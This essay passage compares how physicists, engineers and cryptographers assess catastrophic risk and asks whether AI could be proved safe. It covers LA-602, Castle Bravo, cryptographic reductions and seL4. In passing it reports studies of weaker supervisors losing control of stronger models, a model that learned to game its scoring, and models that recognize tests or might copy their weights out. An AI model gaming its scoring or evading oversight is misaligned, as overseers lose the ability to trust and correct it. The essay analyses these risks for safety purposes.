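In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air, which is about four-fifths nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released made more fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. Physicists could not estimate the risk from past explosions, because there had been none, and testing a bomb to find out could itself have caused the catastrophe.

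The physicists therefore compared how fast heated air would gain energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it would lose energy as light. Colliding nuclei release energy to the electrons around them, which radiate it as light, and the light escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if the nuclei release energy faster than the electrons radiate it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the energy released. They assumed that at high energies every collision in which two nuclei touched would cause a reaction, and that each reaction would release the largest amount of energy available.

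Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602 in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They borrowed the engineering term "safety factor" for the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. Under their pessimistic assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the factor shrank as the air got hotter, and just above a temperature of 10 million electronvolts (over 100 billion degrees) it was only about 1.6, which they called disquieting. The column in the monument had a factor of 2.2. The factor of 1.6 was tolerable because they had already built large margins into the assumptions behind it. They also calculated that no bomb under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature. Even a far larger bomb would not start the reaction, because electrons in a big fireball lose additional energy by colliding with light, an effect named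 after the physicist Arthur Compton.

Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), finds the argument convincing but notes the caveats at its end. The three physicists gave no figure for the risk. They wrote that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but mentioned a "distant probability" that it might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed. They asked for further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor.

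In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a figure from a conversation with Compton, who had led part of the bomb project. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. When he asked the physicist Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had already objected in print in the 1970s that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". His account fits the mood at the test site, where, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Enrico Fermi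 jokingly took bets hours before the explosion on whether it would destroy the world.

Bethe was right about nitrogen. But scientists from the same laboratory misjudged a different reaction less than eight years after LA-602. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recount in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), the designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 and treated lithium-7 as practically inert, but the bomb's fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 too, which added to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

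The Bravo designers were capable people working on a physics problem, and they had every reason to be careful. Their calculation differed from LA-602 partly in its aim. They wanted the most likely yield, and omitting a reaction makes such an estimate wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted only an upper limit, and they deliberately overstated the reactions they knew about, which left some margin for reactions they didn't know about.

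### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues take Bravo as one case of a general problem. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, the figure is true only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. What we want to know is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

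The vertical bar means "given that". The expert supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*). Suppose this figure is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it does. The first term is about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Refining the expert's calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion would not noticeably change the total.

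Retraction rates offer one check on the guess of 1 in 1,000 for a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the earth before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model can leave something out, as at Bravo. Someone can also make a mistake in the arithmetic. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill, staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of doses wrong.

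Their main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would consume the earth. One safety analysis put the risk below 1 in 500 million for each year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. It did have a gap, because it relied on the fact that the earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. They closed the gap with a new argument that gave an even lower bound on the risk.

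Some physicists still quote much smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> at an Oxford conference. No argument anyone has written is reliable enough to justify assigning such a low probability to anything.

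Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid every action. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the fears cancel. A flawed argument may also have overstated a risk, but if the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher.

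A second argument does help if it does not depend on the first. In their 2008 paper on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that any that did not could hardly shed their electric charge. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars still showed that the earth was safe, because similar collisions would have destroyed those stars long ago if such black holes were dangerous. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would have a one in a billion chance of all being flawed. But these arguments rely on some of the same physics, as the generators at Fukushima shared basements. Writing about the earlier collider, Kent notes that if the theory was wrong, the bounds taken from astronomy might be wrong too.

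### A limit for the risk of extinction

Stuart Russell has proposed a limit of this order for AI, under which developers would have to show that the risk of human extinction from their systems is below about 1 in 100 million a year. His evidence to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), does not include that number, but it sets out the principle that developers should demonstrate to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines must.

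Whether 1 in 100 million is strict depends on the comparison. Kent gives the same figure for the yearly chance that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the earth, so Russell would let AI add a risk about as large as the greatest natural one that anyone can estimate reasonably well. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 80 deaths a year. Kent would require a much lower risk. British rules for nuclear waste called for a risk below one in a million a year for accidents that would kill around five people. Scaled up to everyone alive, and before counting future generations, that limit becomes about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, ten million times lower than Russell's.

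By another standard, Russell's limit is very demanding. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), recall that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 1 death a year per 10,000 people, about the level of risk that people accept in ordinary life. Russell's limit is 10,000 times lower for each person. But Starr was thinking of people who die one at a time, and he held that the engineer's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that no public body has agreed on limits for AI, so companies and safety organizations have been choosing their own. Russell also chose his own limit, although he wants a regulator to enforce it.

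Showing that a system meets the limit is a harder problem. By the rule of three, showing this from its record alone would take 300 million years without an extinction. Developers would therefore have to rely on a safety argument, which could be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the total risk stays below 1 in 100 million only if the risk given a flaw is below 1 in 100,000. Developers would need a separate reason to believe that, one that still held if the main safety argument failed.

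The industries Russell names do not meet such a standard either. American regulators use a 1 in 10,000 chance a year as a benchmark for core damage, and confirming even that rate from experience would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, more than the world has accumulated. Medicines go on sale after trials that could easily miss a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The comparison does support requiring the developer to make the case, in detail and in advance, to somebody who can refuse. Russell's narrower proposals in the same statement are closer to that. He asks for proofs that a system will not copy itself or break into other computers, and calls these necessary but not sufficient.

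He could also reply that a limit can be reasonable even if nobody can meet it, and that developers who cannot show their systems are safe enough should not build them. In February 2026 he called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble with everybody's lives, as Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026). Price gives the general reason, which is that we must take worse outcomes seriously at lower probabilities. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for AI, though it is not obvious what the equivalent of one flight would be for an AI system.

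In 2025 Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate and publish the "Compton constant", the probability that the race to build highly capable AI ends with people losing control of it. He hoped that a figure several companies agreed on would create political support for common rules. His own estimate, above 90 percent, drew on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three colleagues at MIT. They had language models of different ability play games in which one had to supervise or outwit another, and used the results to calculate how often a weaker supervisor would keep control of a stronger system. When the gap in ability was equivalent to one that would let the stronger player score about 91 percent in chess, the supervisor succeeded about half the time in the most favourable game and much less often in the others.

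The name is an odd choice, because Compton's figure probably did not come from a calculation and the real argument, in LA-602, produced no probability. Tegmark's own figure depends on how closely a few games resemble the supervision of a system that runs a laboratory or a company's computers, and the resemblance may be slight. But even if his argument has only one chance in ten of being sound, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is not, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 9 percent, which is nine million times Russell's limit. A weak argument can therefore be enough to show that a risk is too high to accept, while showing that it is below 1 in 100 million would take an extraordinarily strong one. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to give Tegmark's argument almost no weight.

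### Turbojets became safe without a proof

Yann LeCun would give advance proof almost no role in making AI safe. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he compares people who fear AI to someone in 1960 who imagines that engineers will build a transatlantic jet and put a thousand passengers on board without testing it, which nobody would do. Airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", in ways that most people would not understand even if an engineer explained them, and no one proved beforehand that this would work.

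This is right as history, and Butler and Finelli's result strengthens it, because one of the safest technologies ever built could not have met a demand for proof of safety in advance. But according to an editor's note in the interview, thousands of passengers died in that trial and error. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air within three months in 1954. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure, as flights would, until the metal tore. The manufacturer had tested the cabin at twice its working pressure, so the safety factor was ample for a single flight, but thousands of flights fatigued the metal, a problem later designers knew to look for.

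Besides refinement, LeCun proposes a guarantee. In the same interview he says designers can build objectives into an AI system so that "by construction" it cannot produce an output that violates them. Like the theorem about the lift, this guarantee needs a specification. LeCun thinks writing one is not so hard, because it resembles writing laws for people. Laws work tolerably well, but they depend on courts to interpret them, and people often find loopholes.

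Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, draws nearly the opposite lesson from aviation in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the death rate per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Barak does not think AI developers have 50 years, and he compares their progress to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. They also have no single outcome to count, as airlines can count safe landings, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

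A hundredfold improvement in 50 years means that the risk fell by almost 9 percent a year. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe from AI started at 1 in 100 and fell at that rate, it would take 150 years to reach Russell's limit, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way would be about 11 percent. AI safety research might well go faster, since researchers can test a model thousands of times in an afternoon and have other models help. But the aviation industry improved by investigating crashes, and after each crash there were still investigators, other aircraft and passengers who wanted to fly. LeCun expects that people will likewise be able to survive AI's failures and learn from them. Barak also thinks that humanity could survive a superintelligence with the wrong aims. If they are mistaken, researchers would have to make AI safe enough before its first serious failure, without the chance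 to learn from accidents that aviation had.

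## Cryptography: proofs that rest on unproved assumptions

Cryptographers also have to get a system right before its first serious failure. A bank cannot take back a secret that a thief has read, and a thief who can read the bank's messages has every reason to keep quiet about it. Cryptographers therefore rely on proofs more than bridge or aircraft engineers do. They also have decades of experience with capable people attacking systems that had been proved secure.

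### The one-time pad

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories proved that the one-time pad cipher keeps a message secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, and the sender shifts each letter of the message by the matching letter of the key (A shifts by 0, B by 1 and so on). With the key KTD, the message YES becomes IXV. An attacker who tries every key will find that KTD turns IXV back into YES, but also that VXX turns it into NAY. Every three-letter word comes from exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely, so the attacker learns only the length of the message. The lecture notes *Perfect Secrecy* give the definition in symbols:

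*P*(*x* | *y*) = *P*(*x*)

In words, message *x* is exactly as probable after the attacker has seen the ciphertext *y* as it was before.

This secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If there were 17,576 possible three-letter messages but only 1,000 keys, an attacker could try every key and rule out the messages that none of them produced. An embassy that wants to send a gigabyte in secret must therefore first deliver a gigabyte of key by a safe route. Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* notes that this burden has limited commercial use of the pad, though soldiers and diplomats have used it.

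The theorem also assumes that nobody uses a key twice. Soviet agencies reused keys in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 of their messages. Shannon's proof is as strong as any in engineering, but it covers only secrecy, not tampering. An attacker who guesses that IXV stands for YES can replace it with XTB, which the receiver will decrypt as NAY.

### How a reduction works

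Most users want to protect a lot of traffic with one short key. An attacker with unlimited time could try every such key, so cryptographers claim security only against attackers with limited computing power. Nobody has proved even that claim for any practical short-key cipher without relying on unproved assumptions. Cryptographers instead use a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard.

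A digital signature is a good example. Alice has a function *f* that anyone can compute but only she can reverse, because reversing it takes a secret that she keeps. A public hash function *h* turns any message *m* into a number that looks random. Alice's signature on *m* is the number *s* for which *f*(*s*) = *h*(*m*). Anyone can check the signature by computing *f*(*s*), but only Alice should be able to find it.

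A cryptographer first defines the attacker. In the standard definition for digital signatures, which dates from 1984, the attacker is a program that can get Alice's signature on any messages it chooses. It succeeds if it then produces a valid signature on a message she never signed.

The proof assumes that, given a random number *y*, nobody without Alice's secret can find the *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *y* in any reasonable time. It also treats the outputs of *h* as truly random, which is an idealization.

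The last step uses the attacker to reverse *f*. Suppose a program can forge Alice's signatures, and Bob, who does not know her secret, wants to reverse *f* at *y*. He runs the program and plays the part of Alice. When the program asks for the hash of a message, Bob picks a random *s* and replies with *f*(*s*), which looks random. If the program later asks for a signature on that message, he can give it *s*. But Bob also guesses which message the program will forge a signature on, and for that message he gives *y* as the hash. If he guesses correctly, the forged signature is a number that *f* turns into *y*, which is what he wanted. Anyone who can forge signatures can therefore also reverse *f*, so forgery is impossible if nobody can reverse *f*.

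Bob does not need to know how the forging program works. The proof therefore covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within the definition, which neither a bridge's safety factor nor a fault tree can do.

### What a reduction is worth in bits

If the program asks for the hashes of 2<sup>30</sup> messages, about a billion, Bob has only a 1 in 2<sup>30</sup> chance of guessing the right one, so he may have to run the program that many times.

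Cryptographers measure security in bits, where *n* bits means that the best attack takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Suppose that reversing *f* takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Since Bob can do it with 2<sup>30</sup> runs of the forging program, each run must take at least

2<sup>128</sup> / 2<sup>30</sup> = 2<sup>98</sup> steps

If the assumption holds at 128 bits of security, the proof guarantees only 98. A billion computers, each taking a billion steps a second, would need about 11 trillion years for 2<sup>128</sup> steps and about 10,000 years for 2<sup>98</sup>. The lower figure would still be a comfortable margin, but a real attacker can compute far more than a billion hashes, and the proof guarantees less security as the number of hashes grows.

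A reduction that loses little is called tight. A loose one may reflect a clumsy proof rather than a weak scheme. Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a tighter proof for a signature scheme of this kind based on RSA, a widely used function of the same type as *f*. His proof loses only a factor equal to the number of messages Alice signs. If she signs about a million (2<sup>20</sup>), the same scheme has 108 proved bits instead of 98.

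Sometimes, though, the loss is real. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a signature scheme called MQDSS, which reached the second round of a contest run by the US standards agency NIST. Its designers claimed 128 bits of security for one set of parameters, but their reduction showed only how security grows as the keys get longer, not how secure keys of a particular size are. In August 2019 two researchers showed how to forge a signature in 2<sup>95</sup> operations, about eight billion times fewer than claimed, without contradicting the proof.

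For schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, Koblitz and Menezes report a loss of 2<sup>504</sup> in one well-known reduction at reasonable parameters. Unless the underlying problem takes far more than 2<sup>504</sup> steps, that proof gives no assurance of security at practical sizes. Confidence in such schemes has to come from the failure of known attacks. *Another Look at Tightness II* (Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues, 2016) criticizes leading researchers for often not taking these losses seriously enough, even for protocols of practical importance.

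### Spare rounds and longer keys

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's web traffic and stored data, has no reduction behind it. Its designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, could show that it resists two well-known families of attack, but otherwise they relied on a margin. AES scrambles each block of data in repeated rounds. When they submitted the design in 1998, the best known attacks that were faster than trying every key worked against at most six rounds, and they gave the version with a 128-bit key ten rounds.

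In more than 20 years, attackers have used up one of the four spare rounds, reaching seven rounds in all. A 2011 attack covers all ten rounds but is only about four times faster than trying every key. Designers choose the number of spare rounds by judgement, much as nineteenth-century engineers chose their safety factors, and some cryptographers think the number is too high. Jean-Philippe Aumasson argued in 2019 that nine rounds in total would be enough.

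Longer keys are a second margin. AES with a 256-bit key uses 14 rounds instead of the ten used with a 128-bit key, so encryption takes about 40 percent more computing, while trying every key takes 2<sup>128</sup> times as much work. Bridge engineers cannot get a comparable gain in strength from 40 percent more material. This advantage assumes that attackers find no method better than trying every key. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, estimated that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 after about eight months, helped by much better algorithms as well as faster computers.

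Koblitz and Menezes describe another kind of margin, an extra check that the proof does not need. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published a more efficient version of a protocol for agreeing on keys, with a security proof. He had removed a step that checked the other party's public key, because his proof seemed to work without it. The original designers had included that step to stop a known attack. Menezes then found flaws in the proof, and some versions of the new protocol were open to that attack. Doorn and Hansson saw the same danger in trimming a structure until it only just meets its calculated target.

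### How proved schemes have failed

SIKE was a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, meant to withstand quantum computers. It rested on a problem called SIDH, from 2011, which involves finding a hidden path between special mathematical curves. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its contest. Within weeks Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, recovered the secret key for SIKE's smallest proposed parameters in about an hour on a single processor core. David Jao, one of the inventors of SIDH, told The Hacker News (2022) that the attack broke the "hard" problem itself. The reduction gave no protection because it only linked the scheme's security to that problem, which had turned out to be easy.

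Longer keys did not protect SIKE either. Under the best earlier general attack that Castryck and Decru list, moving from the smallest parameters to the largest should have multiplied the attacker's work by about 2<sup>79</sup>. Sutherland (2022) reports in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the new attack took less than an hour on the smallest and about 20 hours on the largest. SIKE's margin, like extra cable strength at Tacoma Narrows, was large but applied to the wrong kind of failure. SIDH keeps the path hidden, but its users also exchange some information about points on the curves. Earlier researchers had given a warning by exploiting that information to break versions with unusual parameters.

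OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and detecting tampering at the same time, had a different fault. It was published in 2004 with a proof of security, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker who sees the encryption of one suitable message can forge another. The proof relied on a component that is secure only under certain restrictions, which OCB2 did not always meet. A careful reader could have found this mistake at any time in the 14 years after publication. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in a paper also titled *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, extended the attack to secrecy.

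Mistakes in cryptographic proofs are fairly common. Koblitz and Menezes list ten important proofs that contained errors, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences. One error went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame hurried authors and reviewers, and the practice of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read.

Attackers can also exploit what a proof's model leaves out, such as side channels, which leak information through the way a machine carries out a calculation. Examples are the time it takes, the power it draws and the error messages it returns. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, combined encryption and tamper detection securely. His model omitted the padding that fills out short messages. Two years later, four researchers recovered plaintext by observing whether a server had rejected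 a message for bad padding or for some other reason. The protocol's designers changed it in 2006, and in 2011 another team proved the new version secure, assuming that attackers could not tell one kind of rejection from another. In 2013 two researchers distinguished the rejections by tiny differences in timing.

A definition can also become outdated. The 1984 definition of a secure signature does not rule out someone else later constructing a key that makes Alice's signature appear to be theirs. Nobody would have had a reason to do this in 1984, but it would let a cheat claim another person's winning ticket in an online lottery. In 2015 researchers found that the same trick worked against a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, a service that certifies websites, and could have given an attacker a valid certificate for any site. The designers fixed the protocol before releasing it.

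### Preparing for the next broken assumption

Cryptographers now guard against false assumptions partly by using schemes that rest on different ones. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in 2019, they combined it with an established method, so that an attacker would have to break both. In August 2024 NIST published its first standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, including a lattice scheme for exchanging keys. In March 2025 it selected a backup, HQC, based on a different mathematical problem, in case someone solves the lattice problem.

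The need is becoming more urgent, because a large quantum computer could factor the numbers on which RSA depends. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number, a common size, would take 20 million quantum bits. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million through better methods alone, though the calculation would take days instead of hours.

AI may also weaken these assumptions. The main evidence that a problem is hard is that capable people have tried and failed to solve it. Neural networks have contributed to attacks on simplified ciphers since at least 2019, when Aron Gohr used one to considerably reduce the computation needed to attack half the rounds of a small cipher called Speck. If AI systems can do original mathematics in large quantities, 20 years of human failure may be much weaker evidence than it used to be.

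### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes began their criticism with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). The *Journal of Cryptology* eventually printed it as a "position paper", and its *Editor's Note* (2007) acknowledged that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. In their later survey, they write that provable security does not exist in the strict mathematical sense. They prefer to call a reduction an argument, because people expect to question an argument but tend to accept a proof. They value reductions for making designers precise and for ruling out whole categories of attack, but they dispute how much assurance reductions give. In the late 1990s Victor Shoup had written that such a proof rules out all shortcuts, "even ones we have not yet even imagined", and Koblitz and Menezes think history has repeatedly refuted him.

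The defenders reply that adversaries make rigour more necessary. Goldreich (2006) points out in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will push the system into states the designer never pictured. The designer's intuition is therefore a poor guide, whereas a proof covers every strategy within the stated limits. He rejects the objection that one might as well assume the whole system is secure, because a simple assumption is much easier to judge than a complicated system. Luca Trevisan adds in *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* that programmers can test an optimization algorithm on typical problems, but nobody can test a protocol against attacks that do not exist yet. He accepts that proofs contain mistakes and miss some attacks, but thinks the remedy is more careful proofs and better models.

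Both sides regard a reduction as a conditional statement, so they disagree less about mathematics than their tone suggests. The list of failures supports Koblitz and Menezes against anyone who tells the public that a product is mathematically guaranteed. It does not show that designers would do better without proofs, because it includes no comparison with the unproved schemes that attackers have broken. The example of AES shows that a generous margin and decades of failed attacks can justify confidence without a reduction.

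### The difference between a load and an adversary

Because an adversary searches for weaknesses, we have to calculate the risk differently than for a load. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* makes the system fail and 0 if it does not, and let *P*(*x*) be the probability that *x* turns up in ordinary use. Then

risk from a load = the sum of *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*) over all *x*

risk from an adversary who can find any weakness = the largest value of *F*(*x*)

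If one input in a million causes a failure, a random input has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, while an attacker who knows a bad input can trigger it every time. A real attacker's chance of success falls between the two and depends on how hard it is to find a bad input, which is why cryptographers measure security by the attacker's work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) gives a more extreme example. A program reads one-kilobyte inputs, of which there are about 10<sup>2400</sup>, and misbehaves on 10<sup>100</sup> of them. If it receives a billion random inputs a second, it will not receive a bad one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may still be able to construct one. The rule of three limits only the risk from random inputs.

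### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security specialist Bruce Schneier describes the habit of thinking like an adversary. He once opened a toy ant farm that contained a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address he wrote down.

Yudkowsky calls inventing attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". He thinks this is the easier half of this skill, and that the harder half is building a system whose safety depends on fewer assumptions. A programmer with ordinary paranoia might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because an attacker who can read one hidden part of the disk can probably read the others. A better designer stores only a scrambled version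 of each password that nobody can feasibly unscramble. The computer can still check what a user types, and the designer no longer has to assume that nobody will read the file.

In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky applies this to artificial general intelligence. He once discussed how to stop such a system from improving itself too far overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought improvement that fast was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the design should not depend on this guess, and that the system should pause for approval after a set amount of improvement, however quickly it came. More generally, he thinks developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to fail. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that builders of a very new kind of system need this skill most, because they have no established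 practices to copy.

Some AI researchers reject the comparison with computer security. They argue that a training algorithm is not an opponent, because it only adjusts a network's weights by a fixed rule. A model would become an adversary only if training had already given it aims opposed to people's, so anyone who begins by assuming an adversary has assumed the point in dispute. If training goes well, they say, the model will not search for ways around its instructions, and its remaining errors will be more like loads on a structure than attacks, so developers can sample and reduce them. They add that people in most fields, and parents raising children, manage without a security mindset.

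Yudkowsky answers that the danger comes from optimization, with or without an enemy, because any process that selects strongly for one result will find unusual routes to it. The behavior of the system that wrote "let's hack" partly supports him, since it learned to game its scoring although nobody had trained it to oppose its developers. This is good evidence that a specification comes under something like attack during training, but weaker evidence that the finished model will look for ways around people in general, because it would have to carry the habit into situations where no one is scoring it.

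Both sides hope to avoid a contest with a capable AI, but they disagree about how reliably ordinary training will avoid one. Cryptography cannot settle that disagreement, but it does show that treating an adversary as a passive load would be a worse mistake than treating a harmless model as an adversary. Too much suspicion wastes effort and makes the product less useful, whereas tests designed for a passive load may reveal almost nothing if the model recognizes them. Even a perfectly aligned model will meet human adversaries, so developers need some of the security mindset in any case.

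### What would count as a break?

A cryptographer can define a break so exactly that a computer program can check whether one has occurred. For signatures, the program checks whether the forgery is valid and whether Alice ever signed that message. For encryption, the attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them in encrypted form and has to say which it is. The scheme is broken if the attacker does noticeably better than a coin toss.

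For more complicated tasks, cryptographers compare the real system with an imaginary ideal. Trevisan recalls a paper on electronic voting whose list of seven or more requirements was unwieldy and still incomplete. Cryptographers now imagine a perfect election, in which people vote in secret and learn only the total, and require that an attacker can do nothing in the real protocol that would be impossible in the perfect election.

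Nobody has such a definition for misaligned behaviour. Defining it as any departure from what the developers intend doesn't work, because no referee can compute what they would have intended in a situation they never considered. Lists of forbidden behaviour have the same weakness as the list for elections. Without a definition, a reduction lacks its first step. It also lacks its last step, because nobody knows of a hard mathematical problem that an AI would have to solve to misbehave.

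Narrower failures are easier to define. A referee can check whether a model has revealed a particular password, copied its weights to an outside computer or run a program without permission. Cryptographic methods may help prevent some of these failures, but researchers have also used cryptography to prove that certain AI safeguards must fail.

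## What has been proved about real software and real neural networks

Unlike most proofs in cryptography, a proof about ordinary software doesn't depend on some unsolved problem staying hard, because a program is a finite text with exact rules for running it. In principle, it can be proved to meet its specification in the same way as the lift's control rules. Engineers have done this for an operating-system kernel, a compiler and parts of a military helicopter's software. Others have proved narrower facts about neural networks.

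### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware and stops programs from interfering with each other, so a mistake in it can expose everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to the bare minimum, and a team in Sydney finished proving it correct in 2009. It has 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of processor-specific assembly code (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *seL4*), while Linux has tens of millions of lines.

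The team first wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. They then proved that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow, a relation called refinement. Suppose that a state *s* of the running code matches a state *a* of the specification when both describe the same situation, for example the same programs holding the same permissions. For every request, the team proved:

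*If s matches a, and the code moves from s to s′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ that matches s′.*

As with the lift, this covers sequences of any length, because every step begins and ends with a matching pair. The team could then prove facts about the specification, which is much simpler, and carry them over to the code. For example, a program cannot change data it has no permission to change. According to seL4's developers, the proofs also rule out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows and memory leaks.

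*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports 160 bugs in the C code. Testing found 16 of them, and the proof work found the other 144, about one for every 60 lines.

It was also expensive. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, puts the refinement proofs at about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof for each line of C. The team wrote them in the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, put the labour at about 20 person-years, and *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts it at 22. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives only 12 person-years and a cost of about $350 a line. The larger figures apparently include work on tools that the team had to invent.

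*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* also reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. A specification ten times as long would therefore take about 100 times the work, while ten separate components as complicated as seL4 would take only ten times as much. This is a strong reason to build systems from small parts with narrow connections between them. Changes also take a lot of work. Donaldson notes that after the team added one feature to the kernel, proving it correct again took about a person-year.

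### What the proof leaves out

In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers assume that the hardware, the assembly code and the roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct, and that no other device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory. They once also had to assume that the compiler correctly translated the C code into the processor's own instructions. On some kinds of processor, an automatic tool now proves that the translation matches the C code.

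The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, which the developers know omits timing. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let one program work out another's secrets from differences in timing. These flaws did not make any theorem about seL4 false, but a user who had read only the word "confidentiality" might have expected more protection. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the kernel, warns in *The Proof* that a formal proof establishes exactly what somebody stated, which may differ from what they wanted.

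### Attacks on a verified helicopter

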